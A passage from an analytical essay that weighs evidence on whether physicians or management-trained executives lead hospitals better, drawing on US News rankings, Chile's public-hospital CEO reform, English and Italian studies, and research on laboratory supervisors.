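| Safety grade, spring 2019 | 1.03 | 0.77–1.39 |
| Safety grade, autumn 2019 | 1.23 | 0.91–1.64 |

See and colleagues write that the adjustment "nullified" the link with recommendations, which is too strong. The range only just includes 1 and extends to a larger advantage than they found before adjustment. The summary rating gives better grounds for doubt, since its estimate is almost exactly 1.

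The same patients gave both ratings, yet hospitals run by doctors did better on willingness to recommend than on the summary rating, possibly because recommendations partly reflect a hospital's fame. In the adjusted results, hospitals with 400 or more beds had much worse summary ratings than small ones (odds ratio 0.27), but patients were just as willing to recommend them. Major teaching hospitals had a clear advantage in recommendations but no significant advantage in summary ratings. People apparently recommend large, well-known hospitals even when they have complaints about their stay, and doctors tend to run those hospitals.

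Razick, Monroe and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*, dealt with teaching status more simply, by examining only academic hospitals. They had safety grades for 148 hospitals with a known chief executive. Of the 59 that doctors ran, 17 (29 per cent) had an A, as did 25 of the other 89 (28 per cent). Counting an A as four points and a D as one, the doctors' hospitals averaged 2.8 and the others 2.7.

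Razick and colleagues compared chief executives in five degree groups and found no significant difference in average grades. Those with only a master's degree in business had the highest average, 3.1, but there were just 15 of them. Doctors with a further degree averaged 2.7, slightly below doctors without one. This comparison is a poor test of hybrid leaders, because the further degrees included doctorates and a law degree as well as management qualifications. The study did not adjust for hospital size. It is also small, and from the published counts, doctors could plausibly average anywhere from about a fifth of a grade worse to nearly half a grade better than everyone else.

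### Why the ranking favours doctors

A later study of the US News ranking, *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* (Sankisa, Tatum and colleagues, 2024), also found doctors ahead. It covered 546 institutions in the 2022–23 edition, most of them health systems that own several hospitals. Doctors ran 118 of the institutions. The odds ratio for a higher rank under a doctor was 1.59 (range 1.27 to 2.00), after adjustment for several features of the institution, including profit status and the number of beds in its highest-ranked hospital. Doctors were clearly over-represented in the best quarter of the ranking, but there was no significant difference in the other three quarters.

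US News does not rank whole institutions this way, so Sankisa and colleagues made their own ranking. They added up each hospital's scores in up to eleven specialties and used the best hospital in each system to represent the whole system. This method favors hospitals that score in many specialties. A hospital that scores 30 in each of eleven specialties gets 330 points, while one that scores 60 in each of four gets only 240, although it scores twice as high in each specialty. Larger hospitals tend to cover more specialties, and the number of beds in the leading hospital correlated with rank at 0.74. Sankisa and colleagues adjusted for beds but not for teaching status.

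Teaching status matters because American doctors are far more likely to run academic and highly ranked hospitals than ordinary ones.

| American hospitals | Share with a doctor as chief executive | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not major teaching hospitals, 2019 | 5% | See and colleagues |
| Major teaching hospitals, 2019 | 27% | See and colleagues |
| Academic medical centres, 2024 | 42% | Razick and colleagues |
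| Ranked 51–100 for cancer, 2009 | 36% | Goodall |
| Ranked 1–50 for cancer, 2009 | 66% | Goodall |
| On the magazine's "Honor Roll" of 21 hospitals, 2009 | 76% | Goodall |

Anything in the ranking formula that favours large academic hospitals will therefore make doctors look better. According to *Methodology U.S. News & World Report 2022-23 Best Hospitals* (Olmsted, Powell and colleagues, 2022), 30 per cent of the score in most specialties came from a hospital's resources, such as its technology, nurse staffing and number of patients. Another 37.5 per cent came from outcomes, mainly whether patients survived for 30 days, and 5 per cent from patients' experience. The remaining 27.5 per cent came from a survey asking specialists to name up to five hospitals they considered best for difficult cases. In heart disease the survey counted for 24.5 per cent. In the 2009 edition, which Goodall used,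 it counted for about a third.

The survey influenced the order of the top hospitals more than its weight suggests. For example, every hospital on a list might earn between 20 and 25 points for resources and outcomes. If specialists across the country name the same one or two hospitals, those might earn 30 points for reputation while most of the others earn almost none. Reputation would then determine which hospital comes first, despite being nominally worth only a third of the total, because the hospitals differ little on the other components.

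*The role of reputation in U.S. News & World Report's rankings* (Sehgal, 2010) measured how much reputation affected the rankings in the edition that Goodall analysed. Ranking hospitals by reputation alone gave the same top hospital as the full ranking in every specialty, and the two rankings agreed on 89 per cent of the top 20. Among the top 50 hospitals, reputation had almost no relationship with objective measures of quality. These results apply mainly to the order within the top 50, so they have less bearing on the lower half of each of Goodall's lists.

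This weakens the evidence for doctors but does not eliminate it. Specialists may think well of a hospital because an eminent colleague runs it, in which case the doctor would have raised the score, though with little benefit to patients. The ranking also focuses on patients with serious and complicated conditions, and a doctor in charge might help them in ways that a general safety grade would not measure. Goodall could have tested this by comparing doctors and managers on the survival component alone, but the paper gives results only for the total score.

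Hospitals run by doctors had no clear advantage in safety grades. Neither size nor teaching status was significantly related to the grades, so See and colleagues left both out of that analysis. These results are what one would expect if doctors' advantage in the ranking came from the kind of hospital they run. However, safety grades are coarse, and about 60 per cent of hospitals had an A or a B, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

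The magazine has since changed its method, making a better test possible. Olmsted and colleagues had already given less weight to doctors who named their own hospital, and compressed the survey results so that the most famous hospitals stood out less. In May 2026 US News removed the survey from its heart ranking, along with credit for the number of patients treated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US News revises Best Hospitals methodology*. Outcomes now make up 80 per cent of the heart score, up from 45 per cent. More small hospitals earned places as a result, Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in August. If Goodall's comparison of heart hospitals were repeated with the 2026 scores and showed a similar gap, reputation and size could no longer explain much of it.

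Two further studies favour doctors, but they also drew their samples from lists of leading hospitals. *The physician CEO advantage and hospital performance during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Belasen, Belasen and Feng, 2023) found that operating efficiency improved during the pandemic in top-rated American hospitals led by doctors. Massey and colleagues found that, among the top 200 hospitals for orthopaedics, those led by doctors did better, according to Araujo's account in the orthopaedic surgeons' magazine AAOS Now. Neither study shows how doctors do as chief executives of ordinary hospitals, which they seldom run in America.

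### What the reviews counted

Half of the eight studies reviewed by Mohmad and colleagues favoured medical leaders, but this count gives equal weight to very different kinds of evidence. Five of the studies examined chief executives or other heads of hospitals. Goodall found higher quality under doctors, as did Tasi and colleagues, and both studies used data from US News. Mkandawire's doctoral dissertation on 60 American hospitals found no significant difference in income, patients' ratings or mortality.

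The only study unfavourable to doctors, by Fares and colleagues, found that hospitals run by doctors in the Arab world tended to rank lower. But the ranking measured hospitals' presence on the internet, which has almost no bearing on medical care. It was based on the size of their websites, the links to them and the publications listed in Google Scholar.

Kaiser and colleagues provide more useful evidence from 370 German hospitals because they examined several medical outcomes separately. According to Mohmad and colleagues' summary, doctor-led hospitals had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients, while hospitals whose chief executives had degrees in economics or business had better finances and better results in hip and knee surgery. If medical training improved care in general, doctor-led hospitals should have had better surgical results too. Perhaps doctors' knowledge helps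 more with pneumonia than with planned operations, which hospitals can organise as a routine. But with many outcomes to compare, some differences in each direction could also arise by chance.

Deaths are the outcome least open to the criticism that they measure a hospital's fame, but the American evidence on them is weak both for and against doctor-led hospitals. Moores and colleagues, cited by See and colleagues, found more deaths from cardiovascular disease within 30 days in doctor-led hospitals, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Large academic hospitals may receive sicker patients, so a crude comparison of deaths can make the doctors who lead them look worse, whereas a ranking makes them look better.

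Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, reviewed 19 quantitative studies of clinical leadership in hospitals up to mid-2015. They concluded that the evidence overwhelmingly favours clinicians in leadership, especially for the quality of care. However, 84 per cent of the studies compared hospitals at a single point in time, and 74 per cent came from the United States. Only about a fifth concerned chief executives, while 60 per cent concerned boards of directors.

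The few studies of chief executives in that review do not justify so strong a conclusion. One is Goodall's, and in another, Goodall and co-authors observed that doctors ran all ten of the top psychiatric hospitals in US News. The magazine ranks psychiatric hospitals entirely by reputation among specialists, and a list of only the top ten cannot show what distinguishes them from other hospitals. In a simulation study, Schultz and Pal found no significant difference between medically and managerially educated executives in their ability to make strategic decisions that improve quality.

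In the remaining study, of 96 Italian public hospitals, Sarto and co-authors found that hospitals led by doctors had better quality, including more appropriate treatment, but worse financial results. The financial disadvantage seemed smaller for doctors who already had managerial experience. That would fit the idea that the doctors lacked management training, rather than that a medical background is itself a handicap.

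Razick and colleagues cite a third review, by Clay-Williams and colleagues in 2017, which reached no definitive conclusion about whether hospitals do better under doctors. The reviews draw on many of the same studies, so they differ mostly in how much they infer from correlations.

### Doctors on boards

The more consistent results in favour of doctors come from studies of boards. Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) examined 102 public hospital organisations in England, where people with clinical backgrounds held about 26 per cent of board seats. Organisations with a higher share of clinicians on the board had better official ratings for service quality. Sarto and Veronesi report that later work by Veronesi and colleagues also linked clinicians on boards to better ratings for financial management and, in hospitals with more independence, to better experiences reported by patients.

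These studies compare boards with different shares of clinicians. On a board of twelve, 26 per cent is about three people, so the typical comparison is between a board with two clinicians and one with four. People from other backgrounds hold most of the seats on both. A board may benefit from having a few members who understand medicine even if it makes no difference whether the chief executive does.

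In the English data, about 22 per cent of chief executives had clinical backgrounds. Veronesi and colleagues found no significant link between a chief executive's background and quality of care, although the board's composition was linked to quality in the same organisations. Janke and colleagues similarly found that English chief executives of any kind had little measurable effect on their hospitals.

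Selection is also a problem for studies of boards, because a successful hospital may find it easier to recruit doctors as directors. Mohmad and colleagues report that the 2013 analysis ruled this out, but data from a single point in time cannot do so without further assumptions. Bai and Krishnan also found that nonprofit hospitals in California with no doctors on the board provided lower-quality care.

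Studies of boards and senior managers disagree on whether hospitals do better financially when doctors help run them. Several American studies found higher profit margins in hospitals where doctors took more part in governance. But Succi and Alexander, whose sample of 1,220 hospitals was the largest in Sarto and Veronesi's review, found higher operating costs per admission where doctors were more involved in management and governance.

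### How executive teams responded to penalties

Almost none of this research follows hospitals through a change. Glenn did so in 2026, studying what happened after October 2012, when the American government's Medicare programme began cutting its payments to hospitals where too many patients came back after treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or a heart attack. Another programme rewarded hospitals for quality. Glenn compared nonprofit hospitals that always had a doctor on the executive team between 2010 and 2014 with hospitals that never had one.

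The method is a form of difference-in-differences. Because all the hospitals faced the new incentives, it compares how strongly the two groups responded. Among hospitals not led by doctors, Glenn gave more weight to those whose earlier readmission rates had followed a similar trend to the rates at doctor-led hospitals, which makes the assumption of parallel trends more plausible.

Readmission rates, which averaged about 21 per cent, fell by 0.27 percentage points more in the hospitals without doctors on the executive team, with a standard error of 0.13. The difference rose to 0.58 points when Glenn compared them with hospitals where doctors made up more than a fifth of the team. There was no clear difference in deaths.

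Glenn argues that executives without medical training focus more on profit, so they respond more when quality begins to affect income, whereas doctors already gave weight to patients' welfare before the penalties and had less reason to change. The managers' stronger response therefore doesn't prove that they provide better care. Some of the improvement may also have come from hospitals being more selective about patients, which Gupta, cited by Glenn, estimates accounted for about 40 per cent of the national fall in readmissions.

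The result also changes when the study compares chief executives instead of whole teams. Readmissions then fell by 0.75 points more under doctors (standard error 0.45), so the plausible range runs from an advantage of about 1.65 points for doctors to a disadvantage of about 0.15.

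## Management training and the Chilean hospital reform

Glenn studied American hospitals as their incentives changed. Chile changed how its public hospitals chose their chief executives, which shows more directly what happens to patients when a different kind of person takes over. Muñoz and Otero's analysis of the reform, published in the *American Economic Review* in November 2025, has the most convincing design of any study of hospital leaders so far. Deaths fell, mostly in hospitals whose new chief executives had studied management. The study provides much weaker evidence on whether a medical background helps.

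### Open competition and better pay

In 2003, after a scandal over illegal payments to top officials, Chile's Congress passed a law on appointments to senior posts throughout the public sector. Until then, the head of the regional health service had chosen each hospital's chief executive at their discretion. Under the new system, the Civil Service advertises the post and an outside recruitment firm grades the applicants. A committee interviews the best and passes three names to the head of the health service, who makes the final choice. The reform also raised chief executives' pay by about 25 per cent.

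Hospitals switched to the new system one by one, starting in late 2005. By the end of 2019, 88 of the 182 public hospitals in the study had done so. The government gave priority to larger hospitals, but in the year before the change neither patient numbers nor the mix of patients had been moving differently in the hospitals that switched. Muñoz and Otero applied difference-in-differences to the period from a year and a half before each hospital's change to three years after it. In simplified form, they estimated

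ln(death rate) = hospital effect + time effect + β × reform + error

The death rate is the number of patients who die in hospital divided by the number admitted, and "reform" is 1 once a hospital has switched and 0 before. The hospital and time effects remove permanent differences between hospitals and changes common to all of them, which leaves β as the effect of the reform. The full version also adjusts for patients' age, sex, insurance and diagnoses.

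The estimated fall in deaths was about 8 per cent, from 2.58 to 2.37 per 100 admissions, or about two fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients. Deaths fell gradually, as one would expect if new chief executives needed time to change how a hospital worked.

An effect of that size is in line with those of other health policies, though it may seem large for a change in one person's job. Muñoz and Otero estimate that the reform cut deaths among emergency heart attack patients by 13 per cent. In an English study they use for comparison, one additional competing hospital nearby cut such deaths by 10 per cent.

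### Healthier patients, new faces and harder work

The death rate would also fall if hospitals started admitting healthier patients. Chilean hospitals have little scope for this, because patients in the public system cannot choose their hospital and hospitals cannot legally turn people away for being too ill. Muñoz and Otero also tested for it, using records of more than 1.1 million admissions from before the reform to build a model that predicts each patient's risk of death from age, sex, insurance and diagnoses. If patients had been healthier after the reform, predicted deaths would have fallen along with actual deaths. Instead, predicted deaths rose by an insignificant 1 per cent, while the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about 8.5 per cent.

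The model can use only what hospitals record, and a chief executive might have kept out patients who were frailer than their records suggested. Some of those patients would then have died at home or in another hospital, but deaths at home in the same municipality did not rise, and neither did death rates in nearby hospitals.

Deaths anywhere within 28 days of admission fell from 3.87 to 3.66 per 100. This matches the fall of two per 1,000 inside hospitals, so hospitals did not lower their own figures simply by sending dying patients home sooner. The evidence on other aspects of care is less precise. Emergency readmissions within a month did not change significantly, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent.

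Muñoz and Otero tested whether changing the chief executive affects death rates whatever the new one's qualifications. In hospitals that had not adopted the reform, death rates did not change after a new chief executive took over.

The new chief executives might also have worked harder because they earned more. Performance pay gave them little reason to, since the largest penalty for poor performance was 7 per cent of salary and about 70 per cent of the scores were high enough to avoid any penalty. Higher basic pay is a more plausible incentive, and it can be tested at the 13 hospitals that reappointed their existing chief executive through the new competition. Deaths did not fall at those hospitals (estimate +0.016, standard error 0.039), but they did fall where someone new took over (−0.067, standard error 0.022).

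Thirteen hospitals are too few for a firm conclusion, but a second test gives a similar result. From late 2016, doctors newly appointed as chief executives could choose a pay scale that raised their pay by about 15 per cent. Muñoz and Otero found no discernible change in death rates in the 17 cases they could examine.

These tests concern only effort. Higher pay may still have attracted better applicants, but nobody recorded who was interested in the posts before the reform, so the study cannot separate the effect of higher pay on recruitment from the effect of open competition.

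The hospitals may have improved partly because they kept more of their doctors. After the reform, fewer doctors left, while turnover among other health workers did not change. Wages cannot explain this, since they follow public-sector pay scales and did not rise. Muñoz and Otero suspect, based on conversations with doctors and managers, that the new chief executives offered doctors other benefits, such as flexible schedules. Research on English hospitals has linked lower staff turnover to lower death rates. But the Chilean staffing records begin in 2011, so they do not cover the first years of the reform.

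### Which doctors lost their posts

Before the reform, people without medical degrees were allowed to run public hospitals, but 99 per cent of chief executives in 2004 were doctors. By 2019 the share had fallen to 53 per cent in the hospitals that had switched. This fall does not by itself show that patients benefited from managers replacing doctors.

The results change when doctors are grouped by whether they had studied management. The table shows how the reform changed the share of chief executives with each background.

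| Background | Share just before the reform | Estimated change, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor without management training | 69% | about −30 |
| Doctor with management training | 20% | about +15 |
| First degree in a management subject | 5% | more than +20 |

Only doctors without management training lost chief executive posts. Doctors with management training and generalist managers both gained them. The share of chief executives with any management training rose by 36 percentage points, from 28 per cent.

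Doctors who wanted these posts apparently adapted by training in management. Chilean universities opened their first postgraduate programmes in health management around the time of the reform, although general management programmes had existed for years. Before the reform, doctors had little reason to take such a course, because they could be appointed without one and in practice faced almost no competition from non-doctors.

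### Trained managers and trained doctors

If management training explains the fall in deaths, the fall should be largest in hospitals that appointed a chief executive with that training. Muñoz and Otero therefore estimated the reform's effect separately for each kind of new chief executive. Their estimates are on the same logarithmic scale as β.

| Chief executive after the reform | Change in log death rate | Standard error |
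| --- | --- | --- |
| No management training | −0.029 | 0.022 |
| Any management training | −0.092 | 0.026 |
| – of whom doctors | −0.096 | 0.032 |
| – of whom not doctors | −0.085 | 0.033 |

Hospitals that appointed a chief executive without management training had no statistically significant improvement, even though these executives were chosen through the same open competition and received the same higher pay. The difference between trained and untrained chief executives was itself statistically significant (p = 0.012), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times if training made no difference.

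The comparison in the last two rows comes closer than any other study to isolating the effect of experience in the core work. The doctors' result is slightly better, by 0.011. The p-value is 0.792, so if the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in five.

That is far from proof that they are equally good. A p-value of 0.792 puts the estimate of about 0.011 roughly 0.26 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of about 0.042. The plausible range runs from about 0.09 in the doctors' favour to about 0.07 in the managers'. Medical training could improve or worsen a trained chief executive's results by 0.069, the reform's average effect among these hospitals, and this study would probably not have detected it.

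The study estimated the largest fall in deaths under doctors with management training. That does not fit a summary by Columbia Business School, where Otero teaches, which credits leaders trained in management "rather than medicine". The study supports the narrower claim that a medical degree alone was not enough.

Goodall and believers in management training disagree over whether to choose an untrained doctor or a trained manager from outside medicine. The manager does better by 0.056 in the Chilean estimates, if the untrained group, who were mostly doctors, can stand in for untrained doctors. Muñoz and Otero report no test of this difference, and the standard errors in the table suggest that it is probably less than two standard errors from zero.

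Goodall could also object that the displaced doctors were not the kind of expert leaders the theory describes. A superior had picked them at his or her own discretion, and the data record their degrees but not their medical skill. An eminent surgeon with no management training might have done better than the average Chilean doctor in the same post. The study shows what happened when hospitals stopped reserving the job for doctors as a group.

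### Does the training itself save lives?

The staggered timing of the reform is a good reason to believe that it reduced deaths. The timing does not give the same support to the comparison between trained and untrained chief executives, because it did not determine which kind of person a hospital appointed. A remote hospital with few applicants might have had to appoint someone without management training, and might also have struggled to keep its doctors. Its deaths would then have fallen less for reasons unrelated to its chief executive's education.

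Muñoz and Otero also warn that better managers may be more likely to study management. They suggest using the training to screen candidates, which in that case would work even if the courses taught nothing. But a government deciding whether to pay for doctors to study management needs to know whether the courses themselves help.

A rough calculation supports their caution. If management training lowers deaths by 6.3 per cent, the gap between trained and untrained chief executives in the table, then the reform should have lowered deaths by about 2.3 per cent on average, because it gave trained chief executives to an additional 36 in every 100 hospitals. Deaths in these hospitals actually fell by about 7 per cent, three times as much. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 per cent, but even at 11 per cent, training would account for only 4 of the 7 points. Much of the improvement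 therefore probably came from better choices among candidates with similar qualifications.

The study also defines "management training" broadly, to include first degrees in business, economics, accounting, public administration and engineering, as well as master's degrees and diplomas in management. Some of the diplomas are short courses for working executives. An engineer counts as trained, and so does a doctor who took a brief course in hospital administration, so the result is little help in determining what managers need to learn, or how much.

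### A doctor's case against outsiders

In a small survey of hospital chief executives by Chile's Civil Service, one doctor argued that engineers should serve as advisers to a doctor in charge. The doctor thought engineers were useful for organising finances, indicators and goals but knew far less than the medical team. According to this doctor, any doctor could end a discussion with a chief executive from outside medicine by saying, "You don't understand this, you can't comment."

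This objection is serious because it describes how a lack of medical knowledge could leave a chief executive powerless. If such refusals were common and could not be overcome, hospitals under trained non-doctors should have improved much less than those under trained doctors, but the estimated improvements were nearly the same. Doctors also became less likely to leave after the reform, which would be surprising if they could not work with the new chief executives. However, Muñoz and Otero do not report turnover separately for hospitals run by doctors and by others.

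The doctor could still be right about what happens in meetings. The range of plausible differences is wide enough that the problem could be real and worsen managers' results by several percentage points. Managers might also have found ways around it, such as by relying on a senior doctor to argue with colleagues. Many people with a stake in the answer shared the doctor's opinion. Doctors tended to believe that the job should be closed to anyone without medical training, and the heads of the health services, who made the appointments, were doctors who agreed.

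### Why English chief executives seemed to matter less

The Chilean result seems at first to conflict with Janke and colleagues' finding that individual chief executives had little effect on English public hospitals. They studied 469 chief executives who served between 2000 and 2014. For up to 95 who had run two hospitals for at least two years each, they compared each hospital's results with those expected from its patients, size and history. They then tested whether the differences at an executive's first hospital predicted those at the second.

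A coefficient of 1 would mean that all of a chief executive's apparent success carried over to the next post, and 0 would mean that none of it did. The coefficient was −0.04 for clinical performance, which includes deaths and infections, −0.05 for the hospital's financial surplus and −0.07 for staff satisfaction, and none of these was significantly different from zero. For the chief executives' own pay it was 0.28, which was significant. Hospital boards evidently thought some chief executives were worth more than others, and kept paying them more when they moved.

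Janke and colleagues also randomly assigned chief executives to hospitals in 100 computer simulations. A standard test showed significant chief executive effects every time, even though these made-up appointments could not have affected the hospitals. The test had attributed good and bad periods at particular hospitals to whichever chief executive was assigned there at the time.

Muñoz and Otero found that death rates are easier to predict when one knows who the chief executive is, and they used a similar test to reject the idea that all chief executives are alike. The English exercise shows that such a test proves little by itself. Muñoz and Otero also checked, among other things, whether death rates changed as predicted when chief executives arrived and left. Their main result does not depend on these tests, because it comes from the timing of the reform.

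The two studies also address different questions. The English study tests whether differences among existing chief executives persist when they move, which does not show what would happen if England began recruiting a different kind of person. About 26 per cent of the English chief executives had a postgraduate management qualification, close to the 28 per cent with management training in Chilean hospitals before the reform, but England had no reform that suddenly raised the figure.

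English hospitals are also much larger, averaging about 74,000 admissions a year, compared with about 6,200 discharges a year in the Chilean data. One person may find it easier to change a smaller organisation. Time in office could matter too, because deaths in Chile fell gradually over three years, and half of the English chief executives' spells in a post lasted three years or less. English hospitals whose chief executives had stayed longer had more satisfied staff and better finances, but this could be because boards kept the successful executives.

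One result in the English data favours clinical experience. In teaching hospitals, having a chief executive with a clinical background was associated with better clinical performance, and the association was 0.20 standard deviations larger than in other hospitals. Only 5 of the 25 clinicians among the 95 chief executives were doctors. The other 20 were nurses or allied health professionals, although Janke, Propper and Sadun describe the whole group as "medically trained" in a summary on the economics website VoxEU. If the result is real, it supports knowledge of patient care in general more than the kind of expertise Goodall has in mind, which excludes nurses.

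The advantage of medically trained chief executives in teaching hospitals may not be real. Janke and colleagues tested 80 combinations of a chief executive's background, a type of hospital and a measure of performance. Seven were significant at the usual level, when chance alone would produce about four. Chief executives with private-sector leadership experience had almost the same advantage in teaching hospitals (0.21), which medical knowledge cannot explain. None of the 20 combinations involving a management qualification was significant, so the English data don't support management training either.

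### Business degrees in private companies

Evidence from private companies is less favourable to people who have studied management. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) examined companies where a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. Within five years, employees' earnings in large American companies were 6 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and wages in Danish companies were 3 per cent lower. Profits rose, mostly because labour cost less, but output, investment and productivity did not.

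The results were similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died. This makes it less likely that troubled companies were simply hiring business graduates to cut costs. In Denmark, when foreign demand raised a company's value added per worker by 10 per cent, chief executives without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 per cent, while those with business degrees did not raise them.

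Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to what business schools teach, especially the idea that managers should put shareholders first. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tested whether the education itself was responsible by using the influence of role models on young Danes' choice of degree. Some people study business because someone they look up to did, rather than because they were already inclined to hold down wages. The effect on wages remained, which is stronger evidence that education changes how managers behave than the evidence from Chile. The change did not make companies more productive, however.

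Chief executives of Chilean hospitals had much less opportunity to behave this way, because national pay scales set wages and the hospitals had no shareholders. Muñoz and Otero also suggest that trained managers who choose the public sector may care more about its mission. More employees, especially well-paid ones, left companies after a business graduate took over, while fewer doctors left Chilean hospitals after the reform.

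The studies also divide people differently. Acemoglu and colleagues compare business graduates with everyone else, so an engineer without a business degree belongs to the group that shared profits with employees. In the Chilean study, the same engineer would count as having management training. The Chilean category also includes economics graduates, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' Danish data, economics graduates did not hold down wages as business graduates did. Comparing chief executives with and without business degrees does not test expert leadership, because a chief executive without a business degree may never have done the company's core work.

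### Experience and training below the top

The Italian study of 96 public hospitals partly agrees with the Chilean results. The financial disadvantage of having a doctor in charge was smaller among doctors with managerial experience. But these doctors had learned on the job, and the improvement was in finances, not deaths. If experience can substitute for a degree, some of Chile's "untrained" chief executives may have been better prepared than their qualifications suggest.

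Hospitals may also benefit from management education below the chief executive. Bloom, Lemos, Sadun and Van Reenen (2020), cited by Muñoz and Otero, found that hospitals performed better where more of the middle managers had MBA-type degrees. Only about a quarter of the managers in their nine-country sample reported any management training. The result is a correlation, and well-run hospitals may find it easier to recruit people with such degrees. But middle managers are closer to patients than a chief executive is, and Janke and colleagues, drawing on evidence from England, recommend developing middle managers' skills instead of looking for a chief executive who can turn a hospital around.

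Better evidence that training can improve managers comes from factories. Giorcelli (2024), also cited by Muñoz and Otero, found that American industrial plants performed significantly better after a wartime programme trained their middle managers and supervisors. Because these people already held their posts, the finding avoids some of the doubt about whether such gains reflect the training or the kind of person who chooses to study management. Muñoz and Otero leave to future research whether training improves hospital chief executives.

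## Technical skill and agreement on aims in heads of research laboratories

Scientists run nearly all research laboratories, so there are few generalist managers to compare them with. Most studies therefore compare supervisors who are more and less skilled in the laboratory's technical work. One study of Indian laboratories also considers agreement on aims, meaning whether the head and the head's superiors want the laboratory to achieve the same things. They may disagree completely even if the head is a brilliant scientist.

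Little is known about management training in laboratories. The World Management Survey has a project to measure how American laboratories organise their work, and its web page, *Management in Scientific Labs*, describes current knowledge as largely anecdotal. The anecdotes suggest that many laboratories are badly run and that their heads lack management training, but the page reports no measurements yet.

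### Supervisors who understand the work

The early research was about direct supervisors. In *Some Social Factors Related to Performance in a Research Organization*, Donald Pelz (1956) studied scientists at an American government medical research organisation. They performed best when they saw their chief often but kept considerable independence. This result is about contact and independence, so it doesn't show how much the chief needs to know.

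Andrews and Farris (1967), in *Supervisory Practices and Innovation in Scientific Teams*, studied 94 scientists in 21 teams at a NASA research centre. The scientists described their supervisors in a questionnaire, and judges familiar with the scientists' work rated how innovative it was. Innovation was highest under supervisors with strong technical skills, who understood the details of the work and could criticise it. Supervisors' skill in dealing with people made little difference.

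Scientists whose supervisors lacked technical skill were more innovative when the supervisor left them free to make their own decisions. This would make sense if unskilled supervisors often give bad advice, because staff with that freedom can ignore it. But the sample of 21 supervisors is very small for this comparison. If half of them counted as low in skill, and half of those gave their staff a lot of freedom, each group had only about five supervisors.

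Other studies disagree about how much freedom scientists need. According to the textbook chapter *Leadership in R&D Organizations*, Pelz and Andrews found in 1966 that professionals contributed least when they had either too much autonomy or too little. *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs*, a small field study, found that the output of research and development projects did not vary with autonomy. Both results could be right if freedom helps under weak supervisors and hurts under strong ones, because a study that mixed the two kinds of supervisor might find any average effect, including none.

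Barnowe (1975), in *Leadership and Performance Outcomes in Research Organizations*, used a much larger sample of 963 scientists in 81 groups. He compared five qualities of supervisors, including how supportive they were and how closely they watched their staff. Technical skill had the strongest link with performance.

These studies measured supervisors and staff at the same time, which leaves two other explanations. Skilled supervisors may attract better scientists, and scientists whose work is going well may think more highly of whoever supervises them.

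The second problem is clear in Glaser, *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist – Supervisor Relationship*, which analyses a 1952 survey of 332 scientists at a government medical research organisation. Glaser divided the scientists into 144 who felt well recognised for their research and 188 who did not. The share who found their supervisor very stimulating was 45 percentage points higher among those who felt well recognised. But to count as well recognised, a scientist had to say that the supervisor judged his or her work accurately. People who respect their supervisor are likely to answer both questions favourably. Much of the gap may therefore come from how Glaser defined recognition.

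Glaser also found that well-recognised scientists were 12 percentage points more likely to name their supervisor as important to their work. The difference nearly vanished when Glaser compared scientists who had the same opinion of whether their supervisor was qualified to comment on their research. Good scientists seem to have sought out supervisors whose scientific judgement they trusted. Glaser presents the analysis as a way to develop a theory, not to test one.

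Later studies found a larger role for other skills. *Supervisors in R & D laboratories* (Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, 2004) studied 2,172 technical professionals. Staff found their work environment more stimulating when their supervisors had technical skills, but skill with people and skill in administration mattered more. Staff in stimulating environments performed better. The more stimulating the environment, the less a supervisor's technical skill added to performance.

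This differs from the NASA result, in which skill with people hardly mattered. One reason may be that the two studies measured different things. The NASA judges rated how innovative the science was, but a supervisor can make a laboratory stimulating by bringing people together and getting them equipment, without understanding every experiment.

*Identifying competencies that predict effectiveness of R&D managers* compared highly effective managers of research and development with typical ones. Only two qualities distinguished the highly effective managers: skill in managing groups and interpersonal sensitivity. However, people rarely become research managers without technical competence. If everyone in a sample has enough technical skill, that skill cannot explain why some do better, even if a manager with none would fail.

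### A reform that laboratory directors opposed

Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis (2019), in *Do Managers Matter?*, studied a change of directors at 42 public laboratories of India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which employ about 12,500 scientific and technical staff. For decades, the laboratories had mainly adapted imported technologies, such as tractors and drugs, for production in India.

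In 1994 Raghunath Mashelkar took charge of the whole council and wanted the laboratories to patent inventions abroad and license them to multinational companies. He had done this successfully as director of the National Chemical Laboratory in Pune, which held 88 per cent of the foreign patents granted to the 42 laboratories.

The central government set scientists' salaries, so Mashelkar could not raise them. Instead, the council began giving staff 40 per cent of licensing revenue and fees from corporate projects. Inventors received 35 per cent of that share, the rest of their team another 35 per cent, and other employees most of the remainder. On patents licensed between 2001 and 2006, the average inventor received about $2,200, or 40 per cent of a senior scientist's annual salary in 1999.

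The existing directors did not respond to the new incentives. In interviews with Choudhury and colleagues, people at the laboratories said these directors opposed licensing to multinationals and feared their institutions would become "labs on rent". A director had to approve spending on equipment, so a scientist with a promising invention could make no progress without the director's support.

Mashelkar could not dismiss the directors either. Each stayed until the end of a six-year contract or the age of 60, whichever came first. Mashelkar then chose a successor who agreed with the reform. New directors took over at 36 laboratories, and the last of the old directors had left by 2000. The other six laboratories had no change of director, mostly because the council merged them into other laboratories.

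This study is stronger than the surveys of supervisors because the directors served fixed terms. A laboratory got its new director early or late because of the old director's age and contract, not because its research was improving or failing. Choudhury and colleagues found no correlation between the timing of the change and a laboratory's funding, patents or publications. They used a form of difference-in-differences. The new payments to inventors began everywhere at once, so they cannot explain why results improved sooner at some laboratories than at others.

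### Results under the new directors

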